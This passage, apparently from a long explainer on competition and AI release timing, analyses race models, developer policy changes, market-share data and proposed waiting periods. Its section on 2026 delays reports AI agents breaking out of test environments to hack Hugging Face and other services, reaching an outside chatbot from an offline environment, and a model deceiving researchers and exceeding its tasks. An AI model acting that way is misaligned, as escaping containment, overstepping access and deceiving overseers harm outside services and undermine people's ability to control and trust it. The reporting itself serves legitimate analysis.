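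In the main version of the model, two firms in the same market divide the customers but do not cut their prices. In an appendix, price competition also reduces the profit per customer. In the base example, a 20 percent reduction leaves both firms rushing and raises the combined cost of the race from $10 million to $19 million. A 40 percent reduction makes sharing the market so much less attractive that both firms wait.

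The most important assumption may be that when both firms are in the market, each unsafe system does half as much damage as it would alone, because it has half as many customers. This is reasonable for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but not for a system that could help one malicious user cause a disaster, since that user needs only one copy. If each unsafe system instead cost its maker the full $100 million however many customers it had, Alder and Birch in the base example would each want to release early only if the other waited, so one firm would rush instead of two.

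### Preemption when firms can choose any date

A firm in a two-period model cannot release slightly before its rival, but in Fudenberg and Tirole's 1985 theory of preemption, firms can adopt a new technology at any time. Competition to be first then makes the first adoption earlier, until the leader is no better off than the follower.

Suppose the first firm to release earns 60 if it releases in June, and 10 less for each month earlier because the product is less finished. The second firm always earns 20. Preemption, with each firm trying to release before the other, moves the first release up to February, when both firms earn 20 and releasing first no longer has any advantage.

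*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) applies this reasoning to two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could perform every human cognitive task. The main difference is that a failed AGI ruins both countries, whichever one deployed it, while in the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm that waits is unharmed by its rival's accident.

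Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it and D the total harm from an unsafe one, of which each side suffers half. The leader's expected payoff is

(1 − p)kV − pD/2 − I,

and the follower's is

(1 − p)(1 − k)V − pD/2.

A country faces the same harm whether it leads or follows, so the harm cancels out when it compares the two. Leading is better when V exceeds I/[(1 − p)(2k − 1)], however terrible the disaster would be.

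For example, suppose the risk is 20 percent, the winner takes everything (k = 1), and deployment costs 10. The table shows how large the prize must be for each of three conditions to hold.

| Condition | Total harm of 200 | Total harm of 400 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leading is better than following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The leader expects to gain from deployment | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| The two countries together expect to gain | 62.5 | 112.5 |

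If the prize is worth 20 and the total harm is 200, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20. Each country would rather lead, even though it expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region". A larger disaster widens this region because it raises the second threshold without changing the first.

In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the harm falls only on the side that acts. In this example, the prize would have to reach 37.5 before acting became worthwhile, and greater destructive power would raise that threshold.

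The argument's weak point is that it compares only leading with following. If neither country deployed, each would get zero, which is better than −14. Tan's conclusion therefore holds only if each side believes the other will eventually deploy, perhaps because the prize will keep growing until deploying is worthwhile even for a country acting alone. Tan accepts this premise and treats the rival's acceleration as the default in a race that has already begun. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose 2025 model Tan discusses, look at the stage before the race and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

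The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. If the leader kept only 60 percent of the prize, leading would not beat following until the prize reached 62.5, five times the original figure.

In Tan's model, concern about safety can also speed up a race. Suppose each country puts its own risk of failure at 20 percent and its rival's at 30 percent. With a total harm of 200, each believes leading would save it 10 in expected losses. This equals the cost of deployment, so it would deploy for any prize, however small. Both countries can reason this way, although they cannot both be the safer one. Their incentive to deploy grows with the size of the disaster they fear.

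In these models the danger comes from deployment, but in Fudenberg and Koh's it comes from development, so a system can cause a disaster before anyone outside the company uses it. Two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Each step raises the firm's profit but may trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends.

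A firm whose rival has stopped keeps developing as long as the percentage gain in profit from another step exceeds the chance of disaster. The model assumes that this gain is at least as large against an advanced rival as against one that has developed nothing. The last firm still developing therefore takes the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

To find an upper limit on how far competing firms will go, Fudenberg and Koh imagine a firm that always believes, wrongly, that its rival is about to stop. This firm keeps going if, for example, another month of work carries a 2 percent risk of disaster but would raise profit by 3 percent against a rival that has stopped. Rational firms that see immediately when the other stops go no further than the imaginary firm would, because at that point each knows that its rival will stop as soon as it does. If they find out late, each would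 prefer to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. When the delay is long enough, Fudenberg and Koh find equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

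## Is there evidence that competition changes release dates?

The theory predicts that developers will release too early when going first brings a lasting advantage, and sometimes too late when it does not. In 2025 and early 2026, developers reportedly shortened tests and loosened promises to wait. Later in 2026, some postponed releases or paused training. It is much harder to tell how far competition was responsible for these decisions.

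### Signs of haste

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

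A shorter test isn't necessarily a worse one, since software can now run many checks that people once did by hand. It also delays the release less. A weak test was not worth waiting a whole period for in Choi and colleagues' model, but a four-day test may be worth running even if it finds little. The complaint about thoroughness is therefore more worrying than the number of days.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. A clause added in April 2025 allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In May 2026 the company said in its *Frontier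 Governance Framework* that it would continue to use the Preparedness Framework, and in August it announced a revision, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The clause resembles the race driven by fear of missing out, in which a firm rushes only if it expects its rival to. One developer's early release could make another's easier to justify. But the clause shows only what OpenAI may do, not that any model came out sooner.

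Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic dropped that commitment when it replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

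Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic did not rule out waiting in other cases, and the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic's policy change is the clearest case of a developer naming competition as its reason for changing a policy on waiting. Its argument is close to Tan's, that holding back doesn't remove the danger if a rival will go ahead anyway. Companies have a motive to blame their rivals for unpopular decisions, though this admission was awkward for a company that had made caution part of its identity. The change was to a rule about what Anthropic would do in future, and no release date is known to have moved as a result.

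Release dates sometimes bunch together. In November 2025, four leading developers released new models within twelve days: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the 12th, xAI's Grok 4.1 on the 17th, Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th.

Chance could produce a cluster like that even if the firms were not racing. Suppose each of the four releases one model every two months, on a random day unrelated to the others' dates. In any two-month cycle, the probability that all four releases fall within twelve days of each other is about 3 percent. Over two years, the chance of at least one such cluster is nearly 30 percent. These figures depend on how often firms release models, but a single cluster is weak evidence of a race.

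### Delays in 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped some uses of its most advanced models in its research systems. Separately, early tests suggested that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

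OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives these two events as the reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning (a form of post-training in which a model learns from rewards) on the models it meant to deploy next. It also held back its largest planned training run, while smaller runs continued.

*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests. The model came out on 3 September, first to a limited group. By then, Anthropic had become the second leading laboratory to reveal a pause in some of its advanced training, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed Muse over safety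 and security concerns, according to the news outlet ETV Bharat.

OpenAI paused training again later that month. An agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) had reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then had other agents look for escape routes, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the outside. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with internet access cut off.

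A pause in training delays a release only if the model would otherwise have been ready sooner. GPT-6.1 Astra is a more direct case, because OpenAI had planned to release it in October and cancelled the release in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI's public explanation was milder, saying that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what it had done.

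The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Customers therefore waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an update than they would have under the October plan.

Each of OpenAI's delays followed its own security incident or bad test result. None looks like the free-riding in Choi and colleagues' model, where a firm holds back so that its rival will take the first risk. But the incidents do support the model's assumption that faults are correlated across developers, with a correlation c above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that test versions of their models had got into other organisations' systems, so rival developers probably share some faults. Two sets of incidents are too few to estimate c.

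The delays also show that competition doesn't always prevent a firm from waiting. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Anthropic paused some training six months after dropping its promise to do so, which suggests that firms can pause without a written pledge and that a pledge isn't a good guide to when they will.

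### Did rivals gain from OpenAI's delays?

Bloomberg analysts thought a delay would be expensive in a market where developers quickly overtake one another and customers can already buy comparable models, according to etnet (2026), a Hong Kong financial news service. The best available check on this view comes from economists at Ramp, which handles card payments for US businesses. They publish the share of those businesses that pay each AI provider.

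Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that OpenAI's share rose by 1.1 percentage points to 40.6 percent in September, the month of GPT-6 Astra's release, while Anthropic's rose by only a quarter of a point. In October, when GPT-6.1 should have appeared, OpenAI's share did not change. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Anthropic gained 1.1 points that month, reaching 44.8 percent. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, gained 2.2 points, reaching 6.3 percent.

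So far this fits the view that a provider loses customers by not releasing a model, but the spending data fit it less well. Providers bill businesses by the token, a unit of text a few characters long. In October, token spending grew 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic. OpenAI may have won fewer new customers while its existing ones bought more. It also had other new models to sell, including GPT-6 Sol and Luna, released in late September.

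Investors became less willing to fund OpenAI in the same period. It had planned to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but by the beginning of December it was struggling to raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). The delay is only one possible cause. Others are OpenAI's operating loss, which was about $13.5 billion in the latest quarter against $567 million at Anthropic, and Anthropic's stock market flotation, which had just been completed and was the largest on record.

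### How large is the first-mover advantage?

A firm has little reason to rush if its customers will leave as soon as a better model appears. Better models appear often. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead on its index of model capabilities changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed in front for about seven weeks.

Market share, which k measures, is different from a technical lead. The most useful evidence on market share comes from card payments by US consumers. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) found that AI providers keep between 20 and 45 percent of their paying customers for a year, a lower rate than many other subscription products. Customers switch more around major releases. They are very sensitive to price, and they care much more about having some AI service than about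 which provider they use.

These retention rates allow a rough estimate of k. Suppose the first firm signs up every customer before its rival arrives. A fraction r of them are still there a year later, and the rest have divided evenly between the two firms. The first firm then has a share of

k = r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2.

The table applies this to Alder and Birch in the earlier example with similar systems and a perfect test. The bottom row shows a hypothetical product with loyal customers.

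| Customers who stay for a year | First mover's share after a year | What Alder and Birch do |
|---:|---:|---|
| 20% | 60% | Both wait |
| 45% | 73% | Both rush or both wait |
| 80% | 90% | Both rush |

At the observed retention rates, neither firm has to rush, but this result depends on the length of the period considered. Customers leave gradually, so the first firm's average share during the year is higher than its share at the end. If customers leave at a steady rate, the average is about 75 percent at the lowest retention rate and 84 percent at the highest. At 84 percent, both firms rush. A short-lived advantage can therefore cause a race if most of the money comes early, perhaps because new models soon become outdated.

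The estimate relies on card data that end in April 2026 and leave out free users and business accounts, as Market Business News notes in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. The working paper has not been peer reviewed. Some of the customers who left may have stopped paying for AI altogether.

Businesses probably find it harder to switch. In an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47 percent said their company had replaced the model inside a working application in the past year. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 70 percent of these replacements took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36 percent took more than a month. Only 13 percent took almost no effort. Switching may be harder than these figures suggest, because companies that expected the most trouble may not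 have tried.

If replacing a model takes a month and the lead changes every seven weeks, a company may reasonably keep the model it has, which favours whichever developer reached it first. Many companies avoid this problem by using several developers' models at once. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, reports that the share of large companies running three or more families of models has risen from 68 to 81 percent. Businesses have also told Ramp's economists that customers have the upper hand when negotiating contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic.

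Anthropic's growth is good evidence that a later entrant can catch up. In October 2025, 16.6 percent of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. A year later, Anthropic had almost tripled its share and overtaken OpenAI, whose share was unchanged. Anthropic evidently did not need to take customers from OpenAI, since many businesses pay for both. Choi and colleagues' model does not allow for this, because its firms divide a fixed number of customers.

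There is little direct evidence on how much a first mover gains from its users' data. The lead has changed often, which suggests that user data alone does not keep a developer ahead. This does not show that the data is worthless, because every leading developer already has a lot of it.

Low switching costs have two opposite effects on the decision to wait. A firm that releases late can win customers back more easily, but it may lose more of them in the meantime. The firms in Choi and colleagues' model start with no customers, so the model includes only the first effect. For OpenAI, which says it serves 1.2 billion people a week, the second may well matter more.

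### Why the effect of competition is hard to isolate

Firms may release models at the same time without reacting to one another. They buy chips from the same few suppliers, so a new generation of hardware reaches several of them in the same season, and their training runs finish at similar times. They also read the same research. Either factor could have produced the November 2025 cluster of releases.

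The company is usually the source for why a release was delayed. Outsiders could see the damage at Hugging Face, but they had to take OpenAI's word for most of what GPT-6.1 Astra did in internal tests. Developers rarely announce planned release dates, so the public cannot detect a delay that a developer does not disclose. The public also does not hear about releases that developers brought forward. The known cases are therefore a poor sample of developers' release decisions.

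There is also no comparison group. Every developer of frontier models has rivals, so nobody can observe how long a similar firm without rivals would have tested the same model. Comparing one firm over time doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because models become more capable and tests improve while competition increases. It is hard even to tell whether a rival gained from OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic had paused some of its own training that summer.

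GPT-6.2 Astra shows why it is difficult to tell whether competition changed a release date. OpenAI released it on a Tuesday, after working on stronger safeguards and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Concern for safety alone or competition with Anthropic alone could explain that timing.

To get better evidence, researchers would first need dated internal records showing when each model's training ended, which tests the developer planned, what those tests found, and every change to the planned release date. They could then look at what happens when a rival releases a model unexpectedly. For example, if Alder had planned to release a model on 1 June and Birch made a surprise release on 10 May, researchers could check whether Alder moved its date or cancelled any tests.

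One such change could be a coincidence, but a pattern across dozens of releases would be hard to explain otherwise. Researchers could strengthen the comparison by checking whether Alder also moved the dates of products that don't compete with Birch's. If it did, the cause was probably something else, such as an early delivery of chips. Researchers could also look at accidents that delay only one firm, such as a fire at its data centre. If the firm's rivals then took longer over their safety work, that would be strong evidence that competition had been hurrying them.

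## Does a compulsory waiting period make released systems safer?

A government can require a waiting period without knowing how much rivalry shortens testing. But the period starts when a developer submits its system, so developers might respond by submitting sooner, before their systems are ready. Qi concludes from a model of preemption that any such waiting period makes released systems worse. That conclusion does not follow from the model's payoffs, although it can hold in situations the model leaves out.

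### Qi's race between two developers

Two identical firms start work at time 0, and each chooses a release date. In Qi's worked example, a system's quality after development time t is

q = 1 − e^(−t),

which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. Users value a system at q, and each released system does harm of (1 − q)². Money received later counts for less, at a discount rate of 10 percent per unit of time. The first firm to release takes 70 percent of the market (k = 0.7). The units of time are abstract, so the dates below are not years.

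A firm that has already lost the race has nobody left to beat, so it picks the date that earns it the most, which is 2.40. Its 30 percent of the market is then worth 0.215. A firm that leads at time t earns

0.7 e^(−0.1t)(1 − e^(−t)).

If the first release date t is very early, the leader's product is so poor that a firm does better by following. Leading and following are equally good at t = 0.38. After that date each firm would rather lead, so preemption makes the first release happen earlier, at 0.38.

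| Situation | Release date | Social welfare |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two rivals, no rules | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| Two rivals, harm tax | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| One firm without a rival | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Best date for society | 2.64 | 0.705 |

Social welfare here is the value users get minus the harm from both systems, discounted to time 0. Without rules it is negative, because two systems with a quality of 0.32 do more harm than good.

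Preemption causes nearly all of the loss in this example. A firm without a rival releases at 2.40 even though it pays for none of the harm, and moving its release to the best date would raise welfare by only 0.003. Rivalry lowers welfare by 1.289. A recalculation with Qi's formulas that counts harm ten times as heavily still attributes only about 1 percent of the loss to the firm's disregard for harm. This result follows from the assumption that quality and safety are the same thing, so a firm that improves its product for profit also makes it safer. If extra development made a system both more capable and more dangerous, a firm without a rival could do a lot of harm.

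The harm tax closes 54 percent of the welfare gap between the race and the best date. It makes a poor system less profitable, but the leader still gets 70 percent of the market, so the firms still race. In Qi's formula, each firm pays the tax in proportion to its market share, so the two together pay for only half of the harm they do. If each paid in full, the same method would give a release date of about 0.87 and close about 62 percent of the gap, but the race would still bring the release much too early.

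A safety standard does best in the model. If the regulator forbids release below the quality that a system reaches at 2.64, neither firm can gain by hurrying, and both release at the best date. Quality in this model depends only on development time, so forbidding release before 2.64, counted from the start of development, would work equally well, although Qi advises governments to "regulate quality directly, not timing". Either rule has to be set at the right level, because one that is too strict keeps a good system from its users.

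Qi has both firms in the race releasing at 0.38, but the model's payoffs do not support this. Each firm would get half the market and earn 0.153, while either could earn 0.215 by letting the other go first and releasing at 2.40. These payoffs imply that one firm would release early and the other much later. Social welfare without rules would then be about 0.06 instead of −0.587, although the tax would still close 54 percent of the smaller gap. This also weakens Qi's reading of the November 2025 cluster of releases as confirmation of the model, because the payoffs do not predict a cluster.

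### Does a wait make firms submit sooner?

Qi assumes that a developer must stop changing its system when it submits it, just as a drug company cannot reformulate a drug during review. With a waiting period of 0.19, according to Qi, the firms still release at 0.38, so they have to freeze their systems at 0.19, halfway to release. Quality falls from 0.32 to 0.17 and welfare from −0.587 to −1.144, the worst result of any policy in the paper. If the wait is longer than 0.38, both firms submit at time 0 in Qi's analysis.

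The argument depends on the release date staying where it was, and Qi's payoffs give no reason why it should. The following check is a recalculation and does not appear in the paper. If a firm freezes its system at time a and must then wait for a time w, the leader earns

0.7 e^(−0.1(a + w)) q(a),

and the follower earns

0.3 e^(−0.1(a + w)) q(a)

at whatever later date suits it best. Compared with the race without a wait, both payoffs are smaller by the same factor, e^(−0.1w). When a firm compares leading with following, that factor cancels. The date at which the two are equally good is therefore still 0.38, but it is now the date on which the leader freezes its system.

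| Leader freezes its system at | Leader's payoff, no wait | Follower's payoff, no wait | Leader's payoff, wait of 0.19 | Follower's payoff, wait of 0.19 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.19 | 0.119 | 0.215 | 0.117 | 0.211 |
| 0.38 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| 0.60 | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.292 | 0.211 |

A firm that froze its system at 0.19, as Qi predicts, would earn 0.117 by leading when it could have earned 0.211 by following. Qi's prediction for long waits is even stranger, because it has the firm submitting at time 0, when a system in this example has no quality and would earn nothing.

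In the appendix, Qi correctly cancels the common factor, so the condition for the submission date is the same as the original condition for the release date. But in the next line, Qi subtracts the wait from the submission date. Without that subtraction, firms freeze their systems at 0.38 and release them at 0.57, and quality is unchanged.

The wait then delays the system without improving it. Welfare rises slightly, from −0.587 to −0.576, but only because the release does net harm and later harm counts for less. If the system did net good, the delay would reduce welfare by the same small proportion.

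### When firms would freeze their systems early

The factor cancels because the wait applies equally to both firms, so it no longer cancels if one of them is exempt, perhaps because it is in another country. Suppose an exempt rival is due to release at 1.00, and a firm bound by the rule must wait 0.19. To release first, that firm has to freeze its system by 0.81 instead of working on it until just before 1.00. Its payoff is 0.352 if it does this and 0.211 if it releases second, so it freezes early, and the quality of its system falls from 0.63 to 0.56. Qi describes this effect.

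An exempt rival can also have the opposite effect. If the rival is due to release at 0.50, the bound firm would have to freeze its system at 0.31 to release first, for a payoff of only 0.177. It does better to let the rival go first, work until 2.40 and release a system with a quality of 0.91. Without the wait, it would have released first, just before 0.50, for a payoff of 0.262. A waiting period that binds only one firm can therefore lower or raise the quality of that firm's system, depending on how soon its rival will release.

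A waiting period also forces a developer to freeze its model earlier if it has already committed to a launch date, for example by promising the model to customers or tying it to the launch of a new phone. If Alder has promised its customers a new model on 1 September and a law then imposes a 45-day wait, Alder must submit the model by 18 July. It loses six weeks of work on the model, some of which would have been on safety. The effect should fade once firms know about the rule and set their launch dates to allow for it.

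Qi says a delay backfires only if the advantage goes to the first firm to submit rather than the first to release. But if every firm waits equally long, the first to submit is also the first to release.

### Improving the system during the wait

If a regulator lets developers change everything about a system during the waiting period, they can avoid the delay by submitting earlier. A developer can submit an unfinished version at 0.19, keep working during the wait, and release at 0.38, exactly as it would have without the rule. Qi expects that allowing improvements during the wait would solve the problem because firms would still submit at 0.38 and release a better system at 0.57, but this does not account for early submission.

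The next table sets Qi's answers beside the recalculated ones. It follows the paper in assuming that both firms release together.

| Rule | Submission | Release | Quality at release | Social welfare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No waiting period | none | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.59 |
| Wait of 0.19, no changes allowed (Qi) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.17 | −1.14 |
| Wait of 0.19, no changes allowed (recalculated) | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.58 |
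| Wait of 0.19, changes allowed (Qi) | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.44 | −0.19 |
| Wait of 0.19, changes allowed (recalculated) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.59 |
| Wait of 1.00, changes allowed (recalculated) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

Qi finds that firms submit a system earlier when they can keep improving it after submission, and that early submission then does not harm quality. In that case a short wait does not help, but a wait longer than the firms would have spent on development acts as a minimum development time and improves the system.

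The regulator could stop developers from filing unfinished versions by starting the waiting period only when a system is complete. It would then have to define "complete", and that definition would already be a simple safety standard.

A strict freeze also prevents a developer from acting on what it learns during the wait, a drawback Qi raises in an extension where quality is uncertain. Suppose Alder submits a model for a 30-day review and a tester finds a serious fault on day 25. If repairing it starts a new 30-day period, Alder has a reason to release on day 30 without fixing the fault, provided the law allows it. If repairs never restart the clock, Alder could make large changes on day 29 that nobody has tested. A workable rule might let developers repair faults found in the review and retest only what changed, but restart the clock if they add new capabilities.

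### What people do with the time

Nobody in Qi's model tests anything during the wait, which limits how far its results apply to real waiting periods. Governments usually impose a wait so that someone can examine the system or potential victims can prepare. If hospitals have time to repair their software before a new hacking tool comes out, the tool does less harm even though its quality has not changed.

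In Choi and colleagues' model, which does include a test, a compulsory wait can help. In the example where Alder and Birch both rushed, the rule would force each firm to test first, which raises their combined earnings from $40 million to $50 million. Where fear of missing out could start a race, the rule would remove that fear, since each firm would know the other had to wait too.

The same rule would do nothing in the example where both firms were already holding back, except forbid the joint release that would have earned them more. In the one-firm example, a compulsory wait would cost the developer $42 million if its system had a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, even with the good test. A fixed period has to be the same for risky and harmless systems unless regulators can tell them apart beforehand.

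### What drug review suggests

Medicines are the usual comparison, because companies cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed it. Qi cites Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 US drug amendments to support the idea that review freezes quality. Economists usually cite the study instead as evidence that the amendments, which required proof that a drug works, greatly reduced the number of new drugs without making them much more effective. If they are right, the study shows a drawback of demanding review, but it does not show that companies submitted their drugs too soon.

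Daniel Carpenter and colleagues studied the FDA's target deadlines for finishing a review, which are closer to a fixed period. They reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. The deadlines also may not have caused the problems, since difficult applications take longer to review and are therefore more likely to be approved just before a deadline.

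If haste is the explanation, a short window for examining AI models could have the same weakness, because examiners would have to finish on time whatever they had found. But drug reviewers mostly assess trials the company has already completed, while an AI examiner with 30 days may also have to run the tests. It also matters for Qi's argument that a drug's formula is largely settled before the final trials begin. Freezing it during review therefore sacrifices little, whereas a developer could keep training a model until the day before release.

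### Waiting periods for AI up to December 2026

Governments have considered periods of very different lengths, and some of them do not oblige anyone to wait.

| Measure | Period | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US draft executive order, May 2026 | Up to 90 days | Replaced by a shorter period before signing |
| US Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Up to 30 days | In force, voluntary |
| First Warner bill, July 2026 | At least 21 days | Not law |
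| Second Warner bill | 45 days | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| China's filing system | No fixed period in Qi's account | In force, compulsory |

A draft US executive order would have created a voluntary scheme in which the government could study new models for 90 days before their public release. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that President Trump called off the signing hours before the planned announcement. He said he disliked parts of the order and worried about competition with countries like China.

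Trump signed the revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners". The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

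Those 30 days are therefore a maximum for government access, not a minimum wait before general release. A developer might give the government a model on 1 March and let selected banks and hospitals use it from 31 March, but the order sets no earliest date for releasing it to everyone else. The order also doesn't require the developer to stop improving the model in the meantime, so a company that plans ahead can offer access 30 days sooner and keep its original release date. It also rules out using this scheme as a basis for compulsory licensing or approval before release.

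Some observers doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. Zvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* calls it a licensing requirement in effect, because a developer that refused would risk its relations with the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this view some support, mentioning that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A government that can do that has ways to persuade a developer to take part. Refusing would still not violate the order, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline or if the review is too short to find the risks.

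Critics of the order also object to the review. Zvi welcomes the cut from 90 days to 30 because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle, but he quotes Dean Ball, who asks what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. He also quotes Neil Chilson, who points out that the order sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. The delay could therefore be longer than 30 days, and a developer could not know its length in advance.

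In July 2026, U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which would require a developer to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. Unlike the order, the bill would set a true minimum waiting period, but the government could not use it to stop a release. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains that the bill requires neither approval nor measures to reduce the risks that the NSA finds.

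The penalty starts at $100,000 a day. A developer that skipped the whole 21 days might owe as little as $2.1 million, which would hardly deter a firm with $100 million to gain from releasing first. The developer could owe nothing if it withdrew the model and gave the NSA access within seven days of being told it had broken the rule. A court could impose more than the minimum, but a firm that valued its lead highly might accept that risk. The bill's section on access also does not specify whether a developer that changes its model during the 21 days must restart the waiting period.

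If a developer can ignore a review's findings, the review helps mainly by informing others. This is useful where the main danger is hacking, since warned operators can repair their systems within the 21 days. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), which predates both the order and the bill, argues that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. That is too harsh for hacking risks, but fairer where the danger lies in the model itself and only the developer can fix it.

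Warner's second bill set the period at 45 days. He introduced the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. A Republican objection blocked it in September. Warner promised to keep pushing for it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senators were also negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

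A 45-day wait would be almost as long as the median lead on Epoch AI's index, which lasts seven weeks. If every competitor had to wait, they would release in the same order and customers would get each model six weeks later. Foreign competitors would gain ground if the law did not cover them. A US law could cover the sale of foreign models in the United States, but not elsewhere.

China has had compulsory checks since August 2023. According to Qi, providers of generative AI services must file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass a security assessment before deployment. The regulator had approved thousands of filings by October 2025. Qi treats this as a real example of a compulsory delay, but the system is closer to a safety standard, because a service must wait for approval rather than for a fixed period. The length of the delay depends on the service and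 the officials. Qi offers no data on whether the system leads Chinese developers to submit weaker models, and leaves the question open.

The prospects for US legislation changed in November 2026, when Democrats won majorities in both houses of the next Congress. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will attempt new rules in 2027 but face resistance from Trump, who prefers "self-policing" by the industry. The accord he signed with the heads of leading AI companies in September relies mostly on voluntary measures such as safety audits.

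A new law might not include a waiting period. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she drafted with a Republican colleague. The changes reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) concern safety incident reporting, stricter state laws, and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. None would make a developer wait a set number of days before release.

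## Can a safety standard decide when a system is ready?

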